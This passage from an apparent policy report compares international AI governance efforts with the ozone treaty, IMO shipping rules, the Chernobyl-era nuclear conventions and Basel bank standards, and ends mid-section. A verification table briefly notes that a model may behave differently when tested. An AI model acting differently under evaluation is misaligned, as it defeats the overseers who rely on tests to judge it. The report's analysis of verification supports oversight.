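Opponents reply that excluded countries will ignore rules they had no part in, or write competing ones. The Tribune calls the US–China channel "a duopoly's switchboard" and warns that a dialogue about stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the same fear of a bargain made without consulting other countries. Supporters of the UN bodies add that AI incidents can affect any country, so every country needs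 a say.

The cases allow a rough test of speed.

| Group and text | Governments involved | Start and agreed text | Months | Limits on members' own developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | 2 | May to September 2026 | 4 | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code | 7 and the EU | May to October 2023 | 5 | Voluntary code |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | December 2025 (launch of Pax Silica) to November 2026 | 11 | None |
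| WAICO agreement | 29 at signing | July 2025 to July 2026 | 12 | None so far |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 193 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 11 | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | 46 members, the EU and 11 others | June 2022 (first draft) to September 2024 | 27 | Indirect, through national law; not in force |

The two smallest groups were the fastest. Among the other groups, size explains little, since 193 countries created the UN bodies about as quickly as 29 signed the Shanghai agreement. The comparison slightly favors the UN, which needed only a resolution, while China's partners signed a treaty. The text that took the longest was the only one with legal duties on how governments deal with AI. The extent of a text's obligations may therefore affect how quickly it is agreed at least as much as the number of countries does, though six cases are too few to be sure.

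An agreement reached quickly can also go unused. The United States and China took four months to agree on a channel, and two months later it was still not operating.

The small groups have done little to limit conduct. The G7 code is the most demanding for developers, but it is voluntary. The Shenzhen understanding might restrain armies if the two governments write it down, but it does not cover companies. Pax Silica's members want to restrict what non-members can obtain, which is easier to agree on because non-members have no vote.

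Most of these groups also don't fit the argument for small groups well, since that argument calls for including the governments that can regulate frontier developers. The G7 and Pax Silica include the United States without China, and WAICO includes China without the United States. They are small because their membership follows political alignment. Only the bilateral talks include both countries, and they have produced the least text. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so including both countries may be necessary but not enough.

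The evidence for the objections is mixed too. Rival rules are still mostly a prediction, because WAICO and Pax Silica have not yet produced conflicting standards. The clearest sign of trouble is the case of Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that the United States has drafted a warning that countries which join the Chinese system may lose their place in the American one. The warning is still a draft, but if the United States carried it out, countries would have to choose between the two.

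For now, many of these countries avoid choosing. Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control, the leaders' statement of September. Singapore, a Pax Silica member, is considering an invitation to WAICO. An editorial in The National, an Emirati newspaper, presents the UAE's membership of several groups as a deliberate strategy, on the grounds that AI raises too many different problems for one agreement. Joining several groups gives a country information and contacts in each, but it also makes the country's signature weak evidence of which group's rules it would follow if they conflicted.

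### What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers are countries with large markets or important industries but few or no frontier developers. The Tribune argues that US–Chinese competition for customers gives countries such as India leverage, and that they should use it now to shape the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle them alone. This is a sensible target, since the United States and China would give up much less by agreeing to a definition than by accepting a limit on their models.

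A large market is most useful to a government that is willing to regulate, as the EU has shown with its AI Act. A country's threat to keep a model out is less credible if the country depends on that model. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen acknowledged this problem in December when she said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology. Eight European companies responded with joint plans for chip design and computing, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). If the plans work, European threats might become more credible, but probably not before the 2030s.

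Chips look like the strongest source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply much of what goes into AI hardware. But the Asian suppliers all belong to Pax Silica, so they have already promised to help secure the supply chain they would need to threaten. The Netherlands is constrained too, because Washington also seems to see ASML's machines as a source of power and to want control over how the Dutch use it. The US Congress is working on a bill to restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older machines to Chinese customers, over Dutch and French objections, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

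A chip embargo would also be slow and poorly targeted as a safety measure. Data centers would keep running on the chips they already have, and the embargo would first hurt chipmakers, which do not decide how developers test their models.

Talent is even harder to bargain with, because the many foreign researchers at frontier companies choose where they work. A government can try to attract its researchers home, which takes years, or forbid researchers to leave, which democracies are unlikely to do. No middle power appears to have won a safety concession with any of these three assets.

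### The G20 as a meeting place

Unlike the existing clubs, the G20 includes both frontier powers and most of the middle powers that want to influence them. Its members include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, the EU and the African Union. Britain will chair it in 2027 and has promised to pursue common standards for AI. Britain also has one of the best-funded AI safety institutes, which could help draft those standards.

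The G20 set a modest precedent in 2019 when it endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, with the support of China and the first Trump administration. A shared definition of a serious incident, or a list of national contacts, would be a similar kind of text. Binding limits on developers would be much harder to agree on, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump opposes global regulation.

The G20 also shares some weaknesses with the AI summits. It has no permanent secretariat, and each year's host sets the priorities, so work that Britain starts could lapse when another country takes over. Hosts can affect who attends as well. Trump said in late 2025 that South Africa, a member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami.

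That summit, in mid-December, should bring Trump and Xi together for the fourth time that year. If they announce there how the incident channel will work, Britain could build on that. Britain could start before its own leaders' summit in December 2027, because the chair can convene ministers and officials throughout the year.

### Observers and tiers

A forum can admit a country as an observer rather than a full member. Observers can attend and usually speak, but they cannot vote. Bangladesh became an observer in WAICO, so it can follow the work without accepting a member's duties or openly picking a side. China could offer the same status to Western countries, and the United States could let China observe some of Pax Silica's security work, though not the parts about keeping technology from China.

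An observer's influence depends on how much the members want it to join. The United States was an observer in the Council of Europe's talks and still got companies largely left out of the treaty. The EU, an observer at the autonomous weapons talks, had to fight for its place on the speakers' list. A small country without a frontier developer should expect treatment closer to the EU's.

Tiered membership gives countries different votes or duties inside one organization. Any UN member can join the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, but only the twelve original parties and countries that do substantial research in Antarctica take part in decisions. Seventeen more countries have qualified, including China and India. Because countries qualify by what they do, a government left out of the top tier knows how to get in.

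An AI body could similarly reserve votes on frontier testing for countries where companies train the most capable models. At present that might give votes to only two countries, and most others would find that hard to accept. It would also reward a government for getting a frontier model built, when a safety body should encourage the opposite.

Basing tiers on duties avoids both problems. Countries that host frontier developers would have to report serious incidents, and any member affected by an incident would be entitled to a warning. The United States and China have already agreed in principle to warn each other, and they could also warn a third country without giving it a vote on their models or access to their secrets. In the Australian case, OpenAI would have had to tell the American government promptly, and the government would have had to pass on the warning as soon as it was told.

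## Ozone and shipping treaties that can change their own rules

A duty to report serious AI incidents would need a definition of "serious", and governments would have to revise that definition as models improved. In an ordinary treaty, each revision needs a new round of ratifications, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty has not finished its first round after more than two years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, avoid this problem by letting their members change technical rules without new ratifications.

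The ozone treaty's members used this power to tighten their own targets twice in five years. The IMO's members have used a similar power for half a century, but in 2025 and 2026 they could not pass a climate rule that the United States opposed.

### Three deadlines for the same chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They break down the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had settled what was causing the hole.

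The *Montreal Protocol* caps each country's production and consumption of listed chemicals at a percentage of an earlier year's level. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records. The original text set a cut in CFCs to 50% of their 1986 level from mid-1998, which would apply automatically unless a two-thirds majority voted otherwise.

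Within a year, new measurements had tied the Antarctic losses to CFCs and also found some thinning over populated regions. A 50% cut was clearly not enough. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline up to 1996, where it remains in the amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

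| Agreed | Final limit on CFCs in developed countries | Consumption allowed in 1996–1999, in years' worth of the 1986 level |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% of the 1986 level from mid-1998 | 2.75 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 | 0.95 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996 | 0 |

Under the 1987 schedule, a developed country could use 80% of its 1986 amount each year until mid-1998 and 50% after that. From 1996 through 1999, this adds up to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.65 + 0.5 = 2.75 times the 1986 amount. The London schedule allowed 50% in 1996 and 15% in each of the next three years, or 0.95 times the 1986 amount. These figures leave out small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

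### Adjustments and amendments

The parties could move this fast because the treaty has two procedures for change. An adjustment alters the size or timing of the cuts for chemicals already on the treaty's list. It normally binds every party six months after the UN sends formal notice, and no parliament has to approve it. An amendment, which can add a chemical to the list or rewrite other articles, follows a separate procedure set out in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* and binds only the countries that ratify it.

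The London meeting used both procedures, so their speeds can be compared fairly. It tightened the CFC limits through an adjustment, which was agreed on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). It also adopted an amendment that added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs to the list. The amendment entered into force in August 1992, after 25 months, compared with eight for the adjustment.

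The parties can use the faster procedure on any chemical already on the list. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) gave developed countries until 2005 to phase out methyl chloroform. In November 1992, just over three months after the amendment took effect, the parties used an adjustment to bring that date forward to 1996.

The parties agreed another set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of these also took effect about eight months later, on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). The six-month waiting period began when the UN sent its notice, about two months after the parties agreed. Proposals must also reach the parties six months before the meeting, so a country that proposes an adjustment should expect to wait at least 14 months for it to become binding.

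### Voting in two groups

The *Montreal Protocol* requires the parties to make every effort to reach consensus on adjustments, and allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. In the 1987 version, the countries in favour also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few large industrial countries could block a change that nearly everyone else wanted.

The London Amendment replaced this condition with a double majority. An adjustment now needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. If 150 developing and 50 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 134 votes. The developing countries could supply all of these, but at least 26 developed countries must also agree. Neither group can pass an adjustment without majority support from the other, and no single country has a veto.

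The parties seem never to have needed such a vote, because they have reached consensus on every adjustment. The possibility of a vote still matters, because it keeps a country from gaining an advantage by waiting, as Russia did in Geneva.

Parties cannot opt out of an adjustment, so a party that loses the vote must comply or leave the treaty. Governments accepted this for a narrow set of questions. They kept the right to refuse controls on new chemicals, which require an amendment.

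### Panels, money and trade

A fast procedure is of little use unless the parties know when to use it. The protocol requires them to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels that they convene at least a year beforehand. The three current panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can judge whether a refrigerator factory could manage without a particular gas.

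Adjustments to the ozone treaty must be based on its panels' reviews, so the panels' findings go to a meeting that can change a binding number. The UN's scientific panel on AI reports to a Dialogue that has no rules to change. The AI panel's briefs may be as good as the ozone panels' reports, but governments have no standing procedure for acting on them.

Poorer countries reasonably objected that they had used few CFCs, yet the richer countries that had caused most of the damage were asking them to buy more expensive substitutes. The protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. The London Amendment added a Multilateral Fund to pay their "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra expense of converting a factory. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. Both had joined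 by 1992.

A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can also notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The parties cannot start non-compliance procedures against it until they have considered the case. This gives donors that want the cuts a reason to pay. The UN's proposed fund for AI capacity gives donors no such reason.

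Trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty. From 1990 parties had to ban imports of the original listed chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to non-members. A chemical company had little to gain from moving production to a non-member, because it would lose most of its customers. The parties could exempt a non-member if they found that it was obeying the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to show it.

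Amendments bind only the countries that ratify them, and the trade limits also helped with this weakness. A country counts as a "non-party" for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a government that joined in 1987 but ignored the London Amendment would have faced trade bans on the newly listed chemicals.

Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The parties have also kept extending the treaty. In 2016, the Kigali Amendment extended it to some substitutes for CFCs that had turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

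The treaty's design was only part of the reason it succeeded. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The United States had pushed for a strong treaty from the start. The procedures let governments act quickly on something the main powers and producers had come to accept, but the ozone case doesn't show what happens when a main power or producer refuses.

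### Silence as consent at the IMO

Shipping had a similar problem, because ships and their equipment kept changing and the treaty on their safety did not keep up. Under the 1960 safety convention, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, so a government that had no objection but never replied counted the same as one that refused. Members adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, and IMO's *Conventions* records that none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

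In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that incorporated the stalled amendments and introduced tacit acceptance, which counts silence as acceptance instead of refusal. Under this rule, a change to most of the technical annexes takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Parties usually have two years to object, though a two-thirds majority can shorten this to one, according to the convention's text on i-law. Changes to the convention's main articles still need explicit acceptance, much as adding new chemicals to the ozone treaty requires an amendment.

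The air pollution rules in MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, have 108 parties. Suppose 60 of them accept an amendment in writing, none objects, and 48 never reply. The amendment would fail under explicit acceptance, which requires 72 written acceptances, but it would pass under tacit acceptance, where blocking it takes 36 objections, leaving aside the tonnage test.

In the spring of 2026 the IMO's environment committee adopted stricter air pollution limits under MARPOL for the North-East Atlantic, covering waters up to 200 miles from the coasts of countries between Greenland and Portugal. The limits enter into force on 1 September 2027 and become effective a year later, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). Shipowners therefore have more than two years' notice that they will need fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur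 there. The IMO explains that MARPOL requires at least sixteen months between adoption and entry into force, with ten months for objections and six more before the rule binds anyone.

Unlike an ozone adjustment, an amendment under tacit acceptance doesn't bind a party that formally objects, even if the amendment goes ahead. Tacit acceptance removes the delay caused by governments that don't reply, but it doesn't help overcome votes against an amendment, because the process begins only after two-thirds of the parties voting have adopted the amendment.

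### The net-zero framework

In 2023 the IMO's members agreed that shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, should reach net zero by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was their main way to get there. It would limit large ships' emissions per unit of energy in their fuel, and the limit would become stricter every year. Ships over the limit would have to use credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, which would reward low-emission ships and help poorer countries.

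The committee approved the draft framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). The United States did not attend. On 10 October, before a meeting that month that was due to adopt the framework, three US cabinet secretaries said they were considering port fees, sanctions and a ban on some ships entering American ports if it passed.

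During the meeting the United States also asked members to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance for this amendment. It said the slower method suited such a divisive proposal. Most countries that spoke disagreed. "Explicit acceptance sometimes simply does not work," Brazil's delegate said, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. The draft's fixed dates also assumed the quicker procedure. The shipowners' association BIMCO points out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that under explicit acceptance some duties might have fallen due before the rules were in force.

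On 17 October, members were about to vote on the acceptance procedure and then on the framework when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, so members voted on neither. Among the countries that had supported the framework in April, China, India and Panama voted for the delay, and Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

The motion was procedural, so it needed only a simple majority. That let opponents in London put off a decision without anyone having to vote against the framework itself, although the same kind of vote could have unblocked the agenda in Geneva. A forum that settles procedure by majority would therefore have to limit how long a majority can postpone a vote.

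American threats probably account for at least some of the lost votes, because the draft itself had hardly changed in the six months since April. It is hard to say how many, since BIMCO thought support was already unimpressive in April, when many countries abstained. The framework also went far beyond a normal MARPOL amendment, because it would collect large sums of money and require fuels that are still scarce and expensive. Some Pacific island states did shift to supporting it, though.

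The United States kept up its campaign in 2026. In February a US official warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it adopted such decisions without explicit acceptance, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). In March the United States asked members to stop considering the framework altogether. The framework survived the spring session. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) put the number of supporters at 55 to 59. With that much support, 28 to 30 votes against would have defeated it.

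Members had reserved 4 December 2026 for resuming the adjourned session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that the IMO extended that week's regular committee meeting to cover that day, a decision made on the meeting's first morning, so there was again no vote. Delegates instead approved an outline for a new text. It replaces the two sets of targets with a single path that later splits in two, but does not yet set the targets or the date of the split. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), companies that miss their targets might be able to invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, so they could profit from missing them.

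If negotiators approve a text in April 2027, members could adopt it that October, since substantive changes have to circulate for six months before adoption. The rules would then enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to start complying in 2030.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. In Gao (2026), *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, he argues that a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. This matters because the IMO has no inspectors of its own and relies on governments to enforce its rules in their ports and on their ships. Tom Pickerell, in World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), worries that countries will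 make the 2025 agreement less ambitious to reach consensus. The December outline suggests they have begun to do so. The concession has not yet produced an agreement, and Tonga's delegation complained that the paper was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

The United States could have formally objected and stayed outside the rules, but this would have helped it very little because foreign ships carry most American trade and would still have been subject to the framework. Ports that apply MARPOL are also not supposed to treat ships from non-parties more favourably. A rule that works through markets and ports affects even countries that reject it, which makes it effective but also gives a powerful opponent more reason to block it.

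Work on routine rules continued in the meantime. The December session also set start dates of 1 July 2028 for new engine certification rules and 1 May 2029 for changes on ballast water, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. The dispute did delay a few rules. The North-East Atlantic limits were in the same package as the framework in October 2025, so members had to wait about six months to adopt them separately. BIMCO described them and two other uncontroversial amendments as "hostage".

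### How far the comparison with AI goes

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and frontier AI also has few producers. In both cases, a treaty could cover most of the source of the danger without controlling millions of users. Like ozone governance, AI governance also needs to separate lasting duties from details that will change, such as the level of a capability threshold.

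Measurement is much harder for AI. A tonne of CFCs is the same everywhere, while the AI safety institutes found that how a test was translated and graded could change a model's results. Ozone researchers can also check countries' reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and within a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. No comparable measurement would reveal a model that a company had trained in secret, although large data centers and their power use leave some evidence.

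CFCs also had substitutes. Nobody wanted the damage to the ozone layer, and a refrigerator works about as well with another gas. With general-purpose software, the dangerous ability is often the one customers pay for. A model that finds security flaws can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, and making it worse at one tends to make it worse at the other. Both frontier powers also expect AI to give them an advantage over a rival, whereas armies that used chemicals related to CFCs to put out fires in tanks and aircraft did not expect that from them.

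Trade limits would also be harder to enforce for AI than for ozone-depleting gases. Customs officers can stop a cylinder of gas, though smugglers got many past them in the 1990s. A model can cross a border as a download, and once its weights are public, a trade ban can't get them back. Limits would work better on chips, or on paid access to models that stay on a company's own computers, but the main exporters of both are the United States and its partners.

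Even the ozone treaty's process might be too slow for AI. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, the best models would gain about 16 points in the 14 months between a proposal and a binding adjustment, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. The delay would matter less for a definition of a serious incident or a standard test for a dangerous ability, and a major power would also have less reason to oppose either one.

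A limit on training frontier models would cost American companies money and possibly a lead over China, so the dispute over shipping emissions is a better guide to its prospects than the CFC phase-out. Tacit acceptance would have to be in an AI treaty from the beginning, so the United States would need to agree to it or stay out. The United States called the procedure "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" in its March 2026 submission on shipping, quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net Zero Framework after formal submission*, and could easily make the same argument about AI.

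## Nuclear and banking bodies after Chernobyl and the 2008 crash

Tacit acceptance helps governments update a treaty they already have. After a disaster, they may need entirely new rules and have to agree on them while the public is still paying attention. Governments did this after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. After the financial crash of 2008, they rewrote the world's banking rules without a treaty. They did worse after COVID-19, taking more than five years to adopt a treaty that no country can sign yet. An international body with permanent staff existed before each of these crises, so that alone cannot explain the difference.

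### From explosion to treaty in five months

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

After the Chernobyl explosion, governments turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which they had founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that countries do not divert it to weapons. Its members adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, 153 days after the explosion. Only three states had to consent for it to take effect, and three did so that same day, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It entered into force on 27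 October. Members also adopted a treaty on emergency assistance in September, which took effect the following February.

The negotiators had earlier work to build on. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the IAEA had worked with experts on what a country should tell its neighbours about a radioactive release. Governments did not want a treaty at the time, so in 1985 the agency published the result as voluntary guidelines. When its board called for a convention in May 1986, the agency's staff could turn those guidelines into draft articles. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished both texts in under four weeks.

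They also kept the duty narrow. A state must report an accident if radioactive material could cross a border and affect radiation safety in another country. According to the IAEA, the report must give the time, place and nature of the accident, plus other data needed to assess it. The state must notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the affected states. It does not have to pay compensation, admit inspectors or make its reactors safer. The duty does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the five recognized nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

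The Soviet Union had little reason to refuse the convention. Its attempt to conceal the accident had failed within three days, because any country with a detector could measure the fallout. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system in a televised speech on 14 May, and in August Soviet scientists gave foreign experts an unusually frank account of the accident. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in December.

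This part of the Chernobyl case does not apply well to AI, because AI incidents are harder to detect from outside. Sweden could detect Chernobyl without Soviet help, but Australia learned of the OpenAI breach only when the company told it. A government or developer therefore has a better chance of keeping an AI incident secret.

The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Each must name a contact point that can be reached at all times, and the IAEA runs exercises to test the system. But the system still relies on governments to report their own accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, and no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses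 nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that its plant was the source. The amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, and the convention does not define how much radiation is significant for another state, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the plant was the source. Anyone drafting a duty to report "serious" AI incidents would face the same problem.

### A slower treaty on reactor safety

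A treaty on preventing accidents took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. It covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. Its parties accept general duties, such as having a regulator separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power, but the treaty sets no detailed technical standards and no penalties. Every three years, the parties report on their own plants and question each other about the reports.

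A country gives up little by promising to notify others of an accident, whereas a safety standard could force it to close or rebuild a power station. Governments resisted such standards again after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required upgrades to existing plants where reasonably achievable. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and a conference in February 2015 settled for a non-binding declaration.

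### The atomic agency as a model for AI

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have the agency's inspectors in mind. The inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, not that reactors are safe. The agency sends a safety mission to a plant only if the government invites one.

The IAEA has about 180 member states, which meet once a year in a general conference. A 35-member board does most of the governing. The outgoing board designates 13 of the next board's members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22 by region. Each board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and a few, including the budget, need two-thirds.

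Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare each country's accounts with what they find on site, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with five abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and any one of them could have blocked the report if the board had required consensus.

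The Security Council then has to act, and any permanent member can veto its action. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran later that year. The board had also reported North Korea in 1993, but the country still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Two features of the International Atomic Energy Agency suit AI fairly well. Board seats for technically advanced countries keep them involved without giving them control, and majority voting lets the board act on a finding even if some members object. The agency's inspection system suits AI less well, because the five recognized nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, do not have to accept full inspections and instead offer some civilian sites voluntarily. Almost all frontier AI developers are in those two countries, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement could not require full inspections of them.

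Inspectors can also miss what a country does not declare. Before the Gulf War of 1991 they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement, which each country can choose to accept. All this took decades, and the original agency could attract countries by offering help with nuclear technology to those that accepted inspections.

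Access to advanced chips could serve as a similar offer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would certify national rules for frontier AI, with a second agreement barring exports of advanced chips to countries without certification. The chip supply chain is unusually concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled nuclear goods. The threat of an export ban would work best on countries that import chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and would give China one more reason to make its own.

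Belfield acknowledges that the plan also rests on the assumption that progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power. Better algorithms weaken this assumption because they let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips.

### What outsiders could check

An AI agency would need something to inspect. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* assessed what one party could confirm about another's models without learning its secrets. Existing methods for examining a model's internals cannot prove anything to an outsider, and many properties are hard even for the developer to verify. The prospects are better for verifying things outside the model itself.

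| What to check | Possible method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Sales records, chip registers, location checks | Now or soon | Smuggling, or renting chips in another country |
| Activity in a data centre | Tamper-detecting meters on power and network links | Could be added to existing sites | Shows how busy the chips are, not what they are computing |
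| Developers' records | Audits, logs that are hard to falsify, protection for whistleblowers | Now, if the developer grants access | Auditors may see only what the company shows them |
| Test results | Agreed tests run inside a protected area of a chip | Partly available | A state might break the protection, and a model may behave differently when tested |
| Content of a training run | Checks built into future chips | Disputed | Years of development and installation |
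| A model's goals | Study of its inner workings | Not reliable | No accepted method |

Experts disagree most about building checks into chips. The optimists the Board consulted thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production, while the pessimists thought it was impossible to do well enough for rival states to rely on. Even if the optimists are right, the chips already in use would lack these checks, so the Board suggests starting with self-reporting and secure audit trails.

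Under a simpler proposal, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting it computing power would confirm the notification before supplying the chips. The Board considers this technically feasible. It would not cover a developer that owns its data centres unless somebody checked those separately.

Size determines how easy a run is to find. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the point at which extra scrutiny had become standard in 2024. An H100, a common AI chip of that period, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, if we assume it runs at 40% of its theoretical speed. With 30,000 of them, the run would take

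10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

Including cooling, those chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a large data centre. Belfield expects the biggest run possible by 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, over a hundred times as much. Inspectors could easily overlook the smaller site, but hardly one that draws 5 gigawatts.

Measuring computing power also wouldn't reveal many incidents. An agent can enter a government website without using an unusual number of chips, so the best evidence would be the developer's own logs. Audits and whistleblowers would probably be more useful than metering chips for checking that developers report incidents.

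Governments may refuse checks that are technically possible. The location or capacity of a data centre can be a military secret. One solution the Board mentions is neutral data centres that rivals would build and guard together. These would be expensive, and neither frontier power has offered to take part in one.

### Bank rules without a treaty

Bank regulators avoided treaties. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed on 15 September 2008, and less than seven months later the G20 enlarged a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999 to create the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that had been meeting in Switzerland since 1975, did the detailed work on banks. It published the first part of its new standards, Basel III, in December 2010.

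The standards deal mainly with capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. Before the crash, a bank needed common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, worth 2% of its risk-adjusted assets. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, so a bank with €100 billion in risk-adjusted assets would need €7 billion instead of €2 billion.

Large banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, which gives them an incentive to produce low estimates. A second package, from 2017, prevents a bank's total estimate from falling below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. AI developers also assess their own risks under most current rules, and no AI forum has yet agreed on a comparable minimum.

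None of this binds a government. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) states that the Committee's decisions "have no legal force", and the FSB's charter contains a similar disclaimer. The standards become binding when national authorities write them into their own rules. That is easier than it would be for most AI forums because many of the participants run the agencies that write and enforce those rules. The membership is also fairly small. The FSB has 71 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions, according to CoinGeek's *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*, and both the United States and China belong.

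Members then check each other. FSB membership requires peer reviews, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, and the Basel Committee publishes assessments of each member's rules. Investors add some pressure because they can compare banks' capital, and regulators can make it harder for a foreign bank to operate if its home country has weak supervision.

The reviews have had some effect. According to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, they identified 98 flaws in national rules, and authorities later addressed most of them. But large members can keep their rules despite a bad grade. In 2014 the Committee rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept some of the exceptions that had led to the rating.

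### How far countries complied

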